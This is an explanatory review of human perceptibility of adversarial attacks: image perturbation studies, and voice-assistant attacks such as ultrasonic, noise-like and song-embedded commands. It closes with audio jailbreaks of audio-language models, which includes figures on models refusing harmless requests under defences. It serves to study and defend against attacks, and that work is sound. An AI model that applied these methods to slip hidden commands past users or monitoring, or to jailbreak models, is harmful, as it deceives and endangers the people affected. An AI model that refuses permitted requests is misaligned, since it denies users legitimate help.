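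The method relies on an Lp norm to decide what people can see, treating a perturbation as imperceptible when ε, the limit on that norm, is small. But the changes were slight compared with the distortions already in the images, and people probably would not have reversed a unanimous choice because of them.

Someone who shares copyrighted pictures could exploit this weakness, because a site that uses such a measure to find copies might miss a picture that its owner would recognise immediately.

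If LPIPS serves as a perturbation limit, however, the limit would wrongly rule out the nearly invisible change made by Ghildyal and Liu's attack, because LPIPS scores that change as large. An attacker who wants to stay within the limit needs the opposite error, a visible change that LPIPS scores as small. Their attack does not demonstrate that error, but people called 27% of pairs different at a limit of 0.5, which suggests that it occurs.

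*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's preferences instead of a formula to guide the search for an adversarial example. People pick the candidates that look closest to the original, and the search needs only a few rounds. The method is practical for a handful of images, but not for the millions that researchers may need to train a classifier.

### Recent figures for 8/255 and 16/255

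Attacks on current AI models often use a higher limit than 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph so that a vision-language model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. In their attack, M-Attack-V2, they make the perturbation using freely available image models and then try it on commercial ones. The standard L∞ limit in their tests is 16/255.

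Participants saw 50 images in random order, half attacked and half unaltered, and labeled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They did not see an attacked image beside its original. The table also gives the attack's success rates on two commercial models, which come from a separate comparison of perturbation limits.

| L∞ limit | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Success on GPT-6 Astra | Success on Grok 4.7 |
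|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 44% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 68% | 100% |

The difference between the two limits is larger once false alarms are taken into account. Participants flagged attacked images about 20 percentage points more often than clean ones at 8/255, and 40 points more often at 16/255. They were cautious, flagging only about a fifth of all the images although half were attacked. People more willing to answer "perturbed" would have caught more attacks but also flagged more clean images.

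Whether the higher limit is worth the extra visibility depends on the model. Suppose one person sees the image, being noticed always defeats the attack, and people are as observant as these participants. Against GPT-6 Astra, the attack would then work about 39% of the time at 16/255 (0.68 × 0.58) and 32% at 8/255 (0.44 × 0.726), so an attacker would choose the higher limit. Against Grok 4.7, which the weaker perturbation already fools almost every time, the attack would work about 58% of the time at 16/255 and 71% at 8/255, so an attacker would choose the lower limit.

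With a perturbation as faint as 4/255, the attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra only 13% of the time.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Each of ten participants saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack. The researchers falsely told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Typical change per value (0-to-1 scale) | Images picked |
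|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 0.057 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 0.060 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 0.044 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 0.036 | 30% |

These percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how visible each is. Because every participant had to pick half the images, the four rates would average 50% however faint or obvious the perturbations were. If all four attacks had been invisible, each one's images would have been picked about 50% of the time by chance. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 means that its images usually looked cleaner than those from AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, not that people would miss 68% of them.

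The ranking is still useful evidence about norms. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit, yet participants picked AnyAttack's images nearly three times as often as M-Attack's. Differences in L2 norm explain only part of this gap, because SSA-CWA's changes were slightly larger than AnyAttack's by that measure, but participants picked its images much less often.

### Noise that the owner adds

Some people add adversarial noise to their own photographs before posting them, to hinder software that recognises or edits faces. They have the original and can compare the two versions for as long as they like. They also decide whether the result is acceptable, so the limit on visible noise is largely a matter of taste.

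Laidlaw and colleagues found that people called 11% of image pairs different at a limit of 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. These figures are a rough guide for someone choosing between the two limits, but they come from general photographs. Portraits often contain large areas of smooth skin, where noise is easier to see, and people look closely at faces, so a portrait's owner might notice the noise at a lower limit than these figures suggest.

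Noise that an owner adds to an image to protect privacy still serves its purpose if people notice it, whereas visible noise could defeat an attack that has to deceive a viewer. An owner who cares more about privacy than picture quality may accept visible grain, while a photographer who sells portraits may reject a change that no customer would see.

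## How can one test whether people really notice?

Two studies of the same attack can give opposite answers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, which fools an image classifier by recolouring parts of a photograph. Online workers in that study saw an attacked photograph and its original for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They picked the attacked version 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from people who cannot tell the difference. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), people rated cAdv images one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and the average rating was −1.67.

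### Choices that affect the result

People find a change more easily when they can compare the attacked image with the original. Showing both images together tests whether they are indistinguishable. Most real attacks are closer to showing the attacked image alone, which tests whether the perturbation is imperceptible.

Participants who expect altered images also look harder than other people would. Fazlija and colleagues advertised their study with the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and showed participants examples of odd colours, added noise and sharpened edges. Some warning is hard to avoid, because asking whether an image looks modified tells participants that it might be. Researchers could give people another task and ask afterwards whether anything looked strange, but this would work only once per person, so they would need far more participants.

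Viewing time should match the situation the attacker will face. A driver glances at a sign, while a moderator can study a picture. Viewing times in the studies below range from 63 milliseconds to unlimited. Participants in the SCOOTER studies averaged about six to eight seconds per image.

The size of the image on the viewer's retina matters too. Elsayed and colleagues controlled it by seating people 61 cm from a screen in a dim room, so each picture spanned 14.2 degrees of their field of view. Researchers have less control when they run tests online. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) enlarges every picture to 256×256 pixels without smoothing, because smoothing could blur the perturbation. Fazlija and colleagues allowed only desktop computers and asked for full brightness, but screen resolution still varied. Online listening tests have the same problem, and *On the Exploitability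 of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that they can show whether a recording sounds plausible but not whether a perturbation is imperceptible.

The choice of participants can bias the result in either direction. Experts, such as those who judged the IAP patches, may know what to look for. Careless participants make an attack look better hidden than it is, because random answers do not distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The original cAdv study excluded workers who finished in under 30 seconds. Fazlija and colleagues screened people more strictly, with a colour-vision test and six practice pairs before the main task. During the task, they showed three badly corrupted images and three with written instructions to choose a particular answer, and they excluded anyone who failed two of these six checks. Of the 128 people invited to their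 first study, 74 remained.

The answer options also matter. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, people asked to name the object in a picture can press a "Cannot tell" button instead, so that lucky guesses are less likely to count as recognition.

### Hits and false alarms

Suppose participants flag 42% of attacked images as altered. This hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images they flag. If they also flag 30% of clean images, they are only slightly better than chance at spotting attacks.

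A standard measure of how well people separate the two kinds of image is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. In this example, z(0.42) is about −0.20 and z(0.30) is about −0.52, so d′ is about 0.32. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell the images apart, and a d′ of 1 corresponds, for example, to 69% hits and 31% false alarms. Zhao and colleagues' participants also flagged 42% of images attacked at a limit of 16/255, but only 2% of clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.85.

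d′ separates how well people see the change from how willing they are to report it. All three groups in this invented table have a d′ of 0.32.

| Willingness to flag an image | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 9% |
| Medium | 30% | 42% |
| High | 50% | 63% |

Reporting only that people caught 9% of attacks could make this perturbation seem almost invisible. The formula assumes that people's impressions of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be exactly true.

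A study with no clean images has no false-alarm rate, so it cannot measure d′. The share of clean images also affects how readily people flag any image. Many studies use half clean and half attacked images, but attacks are much rarer in everyday life. If one image in 1,000 were an attack and people flagged 42% of attacks and 30% of clean images, only about one flagged image in 700 would be an attack. People would soon start flagging fewer images.

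### Showing that people do not notice

Finding no significant difference in how people judge attacked and clean images does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a small or noisy study can miss a real difference. Suppose participants judge 50 attacked and 50 clean images, and flag 42% of the attacked images and 30% of the clean ones. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if people could not tell the images apart, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard. With 500 images of each kind, the same percentages would be very strong evidence of a difference.

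A test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can show it is exactly zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points either way. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference above +10 points, and the other checks whether they rule out one below −10. If the data rule out both, the two kinds of image are equivalent for practical purposes.

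At the usual 5% significance level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The examples below are invented and treat every judgment as independent.

| Attacked and clean images flagged | Images of each kind | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion with a margin of ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 30% | 50 | −4 to 28 | Inconclusive |
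| 42% and 30% | 500 | 7 to 17 | People notice, and equivalence is not shown |
| 31% and 30% | 500 | −4 to 6 | Equivalent |
| 33% and 30% | 5,000 | 1.5 to 4.5 | People notice slightly, but too little to matter |

The conclusion depends heavily on the margin. With a margin of ±5 points, the third attack would no longer pass. *baymedr*, a paper on software for such tests, says that the margin should be set by experts in the field or official guidelines, and that choosing it is not a statistical question. For a hidden attack, the right margin depends on how much extra risk of being noticed the attacker can accept.

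### Six attacks that people noticed

Fazlija and colleagues applied an equivalence test to six unrestricted attacks. These attacks have no Lp limit on how much they change the pixels, so only people can show whether the changes are noticeable. The studies had 346 participants in total, 50 to 74 for each attack. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs from ImageNet in random order.

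The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 under L∞. Three changed colours, and the other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) used diffusion models. The table gives each attack's average rating and the share of images on which it succeeded.

| Attack | Typical change | Attacked images | Real images | Gap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharper edges, distorted backgrounds | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8% |
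| ACA | A new picture loosely based on the original | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 43% |
| SemAdv | Shifted hue and saturation | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14% |
| DiffAttack | Altered background edges, overly smooth textures | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45% |
| cAdv | Patches of new colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 31% |
| NCF | Strong recolouring, often of the whole image | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92% |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test, which had a margin of ±0.2 rating points. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times that margin. An attack can fail an equivalence test because the study was too small, but here the data strongly support a gap larger than the margin for every attack.

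The researchers derived the margin by repeatedly drawing random groups of 50 participants from their first three studies. The average rating of real images could vary by about 0.2 points either way between groups. This range measures how much ratings fluctuate, but not how large a difference would matter to an attacker. A margin of ±0.5, or even ±1, would have produced the same verdicts.

The ratings of real images matter as much here as false alarms do for d′. They were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA studies, where participants also took longer. When the attacked images were harder to spot, people began to doubt the real ones too. SemAdv ranks ahead of ACA on the ratings of attacked images alone, but ACA has the smaller gap between real and attacked images.

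The least and most noticeable attacks were also the least and most successful, respectively, but the other four follow no clear order. Participants saw only images that had fooled the classifier, so AdvPP's ratings come from the 8% of photographs on which it worked. Those photographs may have needed unusually small changes. If AdvPP had been pushed to succeed on as many images as NCF, its changes might have been much more noticeable.

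A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, had the smallest gap, with attacked images averaging −0.52 and real ones 0.49. It is designed to transfer from other models to the target, and it stops at the smallest change that works on a separate set of models. It succeeded on only 3.6% of photographs and also failed the equivalence test.

The robust target probably explains much of the disagreement about cAdv. An attack may have to make stronger changes to fool a classifier that resists small ones, and Fazlija and colleagues note that the example images in the original papers looked less altered than theirs. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible flaws appear when an attack has to fool robust networks reliably. Less careful participants may also have moved the original cAdv result towards 50%. The SCOOTER results therefore show only that these attacks are noticeable when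 they have to beat this defence.

The test was also hard for an attack to pass because the viewers had been warned and trained. An attack that passed would be well hidden from most casual viewers. One that fails may still escape notice in ordinary use, where someone scrolling past an NCF image might take its strange colours for a photographic filter. The participants had a median age of 29 and a disproportionate number lived in South Africa, though the gap remained well above the margin in every age group.

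### Can software replace the viewers?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, as a cheaper substitute. They gave it similar instructions and asked it to rate each image separately, which cost about five dollars for nearly 3,000 images.

GPT-4o gave negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack, 61% of those from ACA and only 29% of those from AdvPP. It rated the AdvPP images 0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52. GPT-4o still distinguished AdvPP images from real ones, which it rated 1.81 on average, with only about 4% at zero or below. But it was more inclined than people to call an image real. Researchers who use a model as a first check therefore need its ratings of clean images too.

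Automatic measures of image quality did much worse. A combined score from eight of them ranked NCF first, although people found it the easiest to spot, and ranked AdvPP and ACA last. One of the eight, the Fréchet distance, compares the distribution of attacked images with that of real ones. Estimates tend to be higher for small sets of images, which may have lowered AdvPP's rank, since it had produced about 240 images and NCF more than 2,700.

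The researchers also compared people's ratings of individual images with 15 measures of similarity to the original, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a measure based on a neural network, matched best, with a correlation of 0.46 with the ratings for SemAdv. For AdvPP, no measure had a correlation above 0.10. Some low correlations may reflect noisy data, since each NCF image received fewer than two ratings on average, but this is less likely for AdvPP, whose images received about ten each. An attacker who wants to know whether someone will notice that a particular image has been altered can't reliably use any of these measures instead of asking people.

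### Being influenced without noticing

A perturbation might change a person's answer even if the person doesn't notice it. Elsayed and colleagues tested only whether their perturbation changed people's answers, since they deliberately made it visible, at 32/255.

The researchers showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, each followed by a flickering pattern that cut short their processing of the image. In one session, people had to answer "cat" or "dog", and the perturbation pushed a picture of one towards the other. For comparison, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its strength and texture but removed nearly all its effect on classifiers.

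People made more mistakes with the adversarial version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The perturbation might have caused mistakes simply by covering useful details, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures where both answer choices were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the attacker's label more often than chance, which covering up details would not explain.

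Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test with no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped version of it. They accept that lost detail may explain part of the original effect.

In experiments with forced answers, researchers can also mistake guessing for influence. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement depended on the choice of images and answer options, and that it fell close to chance once the researchers controlled for such factors. Someone who doesn't see a banana in a yellow pattern may still choose "banana" because none of the other options is yellow.

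Veerabadran and colleagues therefore used fainter perturbations, with limits from 2/255 to 16/255, and gave people unlimited time. Each participant saw two versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given object. The last column shows how far people's choices moved from 50% in the direction expected from the perturbation, averaged over all limits.

| Example of the two versions | Question | Participants | Shift (95% interval) |
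|---|---|---|---|
| A dog made more dog-like to the classifier, or less | Which looks more like a dog? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| A photograph pushed towards "cat", or given the same perturbation mirrored | Which looks more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| A photograph pushed towards "cat", or towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (or a truck?) | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

In the dog comparison, people might simply prefer the sharper picture. In the mirrored comparison, one version might look more distorted, although the researchers checked that this did not explain people's choices. The cat-and-truck comparison is the most convincing because people saw the same two pictures but tended to change their choice when the question changed, which a general preference for one picture could not explain. The question was odd, though, since the photograph might show an omelette and neither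 version would look much like a cat.

Even at 2/255, people followed the perturbation 52% of the time in that comparison, which is statistically reliable but only two percentage points above chance. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations followed them 85.3% of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues' participants noticed noise of this strength in only about 3% of pairs, which suggests that a perturbation too faint for most people to notice can still slightly influence them. However, neither study measured both noticing and influence in the same people, and the two used different kinds of noise.

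The effect appeared because people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When participants identified what a single picture showed, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. Veerabadran and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not test, that someone could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, and they point out that a tiny effect might matter across a large population.

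The model used to make a perturbation also affects how much it influences people. In another experiment, with 396 people and a limit of 16/255, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, and with self-attention models, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. People chose the self-attention version as more like the target object about 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, but edge strength explained only a little of people's preferences.

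Larger perturbations can have much stronger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used classifiers trained to resist attacks to guide their changes to the pictures. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. At an L2 limit of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary classifier had almost no effect.

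An L2 size of 30 on Gaziv and colleagues' 224×224 pictures means a typical change of about 20/255 per value, although they call these perturbations small. The results were similar for viewing times of up to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain them. At this size, the perturbation may add recognisable features of another animal, in which case the original label is no longer clearly correct. The researchers asked people what they saw but did not ask whether the picture looked altered.

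Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, that a robust classifier is a poor substitute for human viewers. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, its label matched a person's choice only 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other people matched 85% to 87% of the time.

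## What must a voice attack conceal, and from whom?

People in a room with a voice assistant hear much of what its microphone picks up, and they can't avoid the sound by looking away, as they could with a sticker. The assistant may also answer aloud, which gives anyone who missed the command a second chance to notice the attack. But a spoken command is over in seconds, while a sticker stays in place for people to examine.

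An attacker can hide the sound itself or hide a command inside a sound that people can hear, but neither method hides what the device does in response.

### The device's reply

Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a home assistant, such as an Amazon Echo, to unlock a security system or make an unauthorized purchase. The command arrives in audio that seems innocent, such as a voicemail or a television advertisement. The recording needs to sound innocent only if someone whose suspicion matters is listening and the device obeys without confirming the command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation has little reason to disguise the command.

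A spoken reply from the device can still expose a hidden command. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener notices a plain command 90% of the time and a hidden one 10% of the time. If the device stays silent, hiding the command raises the attacker's chance of going unnoticed from 10% to 90%. If the device answers aloud and the listener notices the answer 95% of the time, hiding the command raises that chance only from 0.5% to 4.5%.

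The objection is weaker if the harm is done before the device replies. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) points out that a notification helps only if the user is present and can still undo the action. A user who hears a confirmation can cancel an order, but can't recall a message the device has already sent. The researchers also considered having devices beep, vibrate or flash whenever they accept a command. They calculated that it would be nearly impossible for an attacker to cancel out the beep with an opposing sound, but they expected users to get used to such signals and ignore them.

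Smart speakers already have a warning light. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, examined how an Echo works and confirmed that it sent sound to Amazon only while its light was on. Network traffic suggested the same for the other assistants they tested, except for a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload some uncertain wake-word matches with its light off. A light is easier to miss than a spoken reply, because someone has to be looking at the speaker to see it.

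### Plain speech from a television

Ordinary, undisguised speech on television has set off voice assistants. In January 2017, a news presenter in San Diego repeated a story about a girl who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa, Amazon's assistant. Hackett (2017) reports in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* that a handful of viewers said their own devices then tried to order one. The presenter did not think any of the purchases went through.

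Three months later, Burger King did the same thing on purpose. An actor in its advertisement said "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" so that Google Home speakers would read out a description (Kell, *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*, 2017). Burger King wanted people to hear the spoken reply, which would give away a secret attack. Google soon stopped its devices from responding to the clip, though they still answered people who asked the same question (Android Authority, *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant*, 2017).

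These incidents show that a command doesn't need a disguise to reach a device, but neither involved anyone trying to avoid blame.

An attacker who broadcasts a command may also have to hide it from the company that runs the assistant. Schönherr and colleagues found that Amazon checks incoming sound against acoustic fingerprints, short summaries of known recordings. The Echo they examined stored 50 fingerprints and received about 40 new ones a week, mostly for current advertisements, and Amazon's servers held a larger set. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon detects that many devices have woken to the same sound at once and tells them to stop. This check should work even if no viewer can make out the command, but it would not help against a recording played in a single home. Schönherr and colleagues also saw the Echo match advertisements that were not in its database.

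### Noise that people cannot understand

Carlini and colleagues made commands that people could hear but not understand. A speech recogniser uses only some features of a voice, so the researchers extracted such features from a spoken command and rebuilt a sound from them. This removed much of what people rely on to follow speech. The researchers adjusted the sound by trial and error, without knowing how the recogniser worked inside.

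They played three commands to two smartphones from about three metres away, with recorded background noise, and asked online workers to transcribe the commands. The table shows how often the phones recognised the commands and how often the workers understood them.

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, obscured version | People, normal version | People, obscured version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
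| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The first command worked as intended, but the third failed completely, because people understood the obscured version more often than the phones did. The researchers had judged that version unintelligible before the test. They suggest the phrase may be so familiar to Americans that participants were ready to hear it.

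*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia et al., 2019) withholds the text of its sample recordings because listeners understand the audio immediately once they know what it says. An owner who hears a device repeat a hidden command aloud might therefore recognise the noise next time.

The test by Carlini and colleagues favoured the listeners, who knew that the recordings might contain obscured speech, could replay them and earned extra money for each correct answer. Someone at home would probably hear the noise once, without expecting a message in it.

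The researchers did much better with full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. Sphinx can recognise speech sounds far shorter than those people normally use, so they built commands from these short sounds. It recognised one such command 82 times out of 100 when they played it from half a metre away. Only 1 of 377 human transcriptions of these commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. In another test, the researchers placed a noise-like command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of people tried to transcribe it.

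This is strong evidence that people did not understand the command, and that most did not even take it for speech, but it doesn't show that they would ignore the sound. The recordings sounded like white noise. A sudden hiss might make someone in a quiet bedroom look for its source, while nobody in a busy workshop would care. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious a nearly unchanged recording would be than a brief unintelligible noise, and conclude that it depends on where the device is.

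Making a command sound less like speech can also make it easier for software to detect. Carlini and colleagues trained a simple classifier that caught 99.8% of the commands made without knowledge of the speech recognizer's internals and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It also caught 69% of the commands made for Sphinx, although its training data included none of that kind.

### Sound above the range of hearing

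Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, removed the audible noise altogether by sending commands as ultrasound, at frequencies above the roughly 20 kHz limit of human hearing. A recogniser can't use ultrasound directly, but a microphone can turn it back into a voice. Ideally, a microphone's electrical output would be proportional to the sound that reaches it. A real one adds a small distortion, which the researchers model as

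output = A · s + B · s²,

where s is the incoming sound and A and B are constants. Squaring a mixture of two tones produces, among other things, a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Tones at 25 and 27 kHz, for example, produce one at 2 kHz. If the attacker shifts a whole voice into the ultrasonic range in a suitable way, the same distortion recreates the voice inside the device, and nobody in the room hears it.

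In this attack, the recogniser correctly transcribes the signal it receives. The flaw is in the microphone, so training the recogniser to resist perturbations would not help. It is also debatable whether the ultrasound counts as an adversarial example, because the recogniser makes no mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, with seven speech recognition systems between them. The attack's maximum range varied from 2 cm to 175 cm, and was 165 cm for the Echo. An iPhone 6 Plus could be activated at 2 cm but never accepted a further command. A separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reached more than three metres with an Android phone and more than two with an Echo.

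The short range means the attacker has to hide the equipment as well as the sound. Most phones can't play the necessary frequencies, so the attacker has to bring special equipment close to the target, where people might see it even though they can't hear the attack. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone leaving a remote-controlled speaker near the victim's desk or carrying one past.

The device can still give the attack away through its screen or a spoken reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could use more silent commands to dim the screen and turn down the volume. That would partly meet the condition Gilmer and colleagues set, though the device might respond to those commands too.

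Software can also detect ultrasonic commands by their physical properties. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes a defence called EarArray, which detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy by using the fact that ultrasound fades faster with distance than audible sound.

### Commands inside songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs so that Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, would transcribe a command. They wanted an attack that could spread online without special equipment near the victim and without obvious noise. Listeners could hear the song, and even some distortion, as long as they took it for an ordinary recording.

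When the researchers subtracted the original song and played only the remaining perturbation, Kaldi did not recognise the command. They suggest that sounds already in the song combine with the perturbation to form the words. When they started from silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like the spoken command, and anyone could have noticed it.

They measured the perturbation with the signal-to-noise ratio,

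SNR = 10 · log₁₀(Pₓ / P_δ),

where Pₓ is the average power of the song and P_δ that of the perturbation. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. Songs that the researchers fed to Kaldi as files had ratios of 14 to 18.6 decibels (dB), so the perturbation had between 1.4% and 4% of the song's power. All of these songs worked.

Playing a song through a loudspeaker required a much stronger perturbation. The ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.7 dB, so the perturbation had about 70% of the song's power. The researchers played these songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone and passed its recordings to Kaldi. With the best of three loudspeakers, the success rate was 90% for one command and 96% for another. They measured success as the share of a command's words that Kaldi transcribed correctly, so some of the transcribed commands may still have contained an error.

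They then asked 204 people to listen to 26 altered songs each.

| | Songs made to work as files | Songs made to work through a loudspeaker |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation's power, compared with the song's | 1.4% to 4% | 68% to 74% |
| Listeners who found the song abnormal | 15% to 28%, depending on the genre | 65% on average |
| Listeners who recognised any of the command | None | None |

The command stayed hidden in both versions, but most people noticed something wrong with the loudspeaker version. 40% of listeners blamed the noise on the speaker or said it sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought it came from the song itself. Fewer than 1% believed they had heard words that were not in the lyrics. Because a bad loudspeaker is an innocent explanation for the noise, the song can remain non-suspicious even when the perturbation is easy to hear.

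Every song in the test contained a command, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with these figures. Rock songs, for example, may sound noisy to some people even without a command.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the recogniser. On iFLYTEK, a commercial system that the researchers could not inspect, "open the door" and "good night" worked every time, but "airplane mode on" never worked through a loudspeaker. None of the songs they tried fooled DeepSpeech, another open-source recogniser.

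### Small changes to an ordinary recording

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, came closest to the standard problem in image research. They started from a given recording and looked for the quietest perturbation that would make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase of their choice. They measured loudness in decibels as

dB(x) = max 20 · log₁₀(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the size of the recording's i-th sample. A digital recording is a list of such samples, 16,000 for each second in their tests. The relative loudness of a perturbation is then

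dBₓ(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x).

The decibel figure compares the largest absolute sample value in the perturbation (its L∞ size) with the largest in the recording. It is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the recording, and a lower figure means a quieter perturbation. Dividing the figure by 20 and raising 10 to that power gives the ratio of the two amplitudes.

Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 speech recordings, with ten wrong phrases as targets for each, and succeeded every time. The perturbations had an average relative loudness of −31 dB, which means their peak was typically about 1/35 of the recording's. The 95% interval ran from −45 dB (about 1/180) to −15 dB (more than 1/6).

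Other versions of the attack needed more or less distortion.

| Task | Average relative loudness | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Make speech transcribe as another phrase | −31 dB | About 1/35 |
| The same, against a simpler way of choosing the transcript | −38 dB | About 1/80 |
| Make classical music transcribe as a phrase | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Produce 50 characters of text per second | −18 dB | About 1/8 |

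The average ratio for speech is close to the usual image limit of 8/255, or about 1/32, but this does not make the two changes equally noticeable. Relative loudness also compares only the peaks of the perturbation and the original audio, which may occur at different moments. It therefore doesn't account for the fact that a perturbation that is hard to hear under a loud word may be obvious in the pause after it.

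Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference in volume between someone talking and the background noise in a quiet room. People can often hear that noise once the talking stops. Carlini and Wagner call the perturbation nearly inaudible and invite readers to listen for themselves, but this is weaker evidence than a controlled listening test.

The attack was also fragile. According to *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019), most of Carlini and Wagner's examples stop working after someone adds random noise too faint to hear. They also had full access to DeepSpeech and gave it the altered files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker. The attack was therefore better suited to a program that receives an exact copy of a file than to a voice assistant in someone's living room.

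Even an inaudible perturbation may leave visible evidence in the transcript. If someone reads it, the false phrase reveals the attack, just as a spoken confirmation would. The attacker benefits most when software acts on the transcript before anyone reads it.

Carlini and Wagner could also make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when someone was speaking. An attacker might use this to get a spoken message past automatic monitoring. The intended listeners, like the viewers of a pirated stream, would tolerate audible noise.

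### When the attacker is the user

Many current voice systems use audio-language models, which can interpret speech directly and hold a conversation. Much of the research on attacking them concerns jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its safety rules. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user and so has little need for stealth. For example, *Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses fully audible synthetic speech and reached a 98% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

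*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of jailbreak on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests. It also tests a guard program that screens the audio and a written instruction telling the model to be careful. The table's first four rows show how often the models complied, and the last row shows how often they refused harmless requests.

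| Request | No added defence | Guard program | Defensive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, spoken plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful, with an openly stated jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Harmful, presented as part of a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful, repeated with different voices and ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Harmless, but refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

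These attackers may have to hide their intent from software, but they don't have to hide any sound from people. The guard program stopped nearly all the openly stated jailbreaks but hardly any that varied the voice. The voice-variation attack counts as successful if any one attempt works, and a user alone with a model can keep trying. An attacker in someone else's living room risks being overheard with each attempt.

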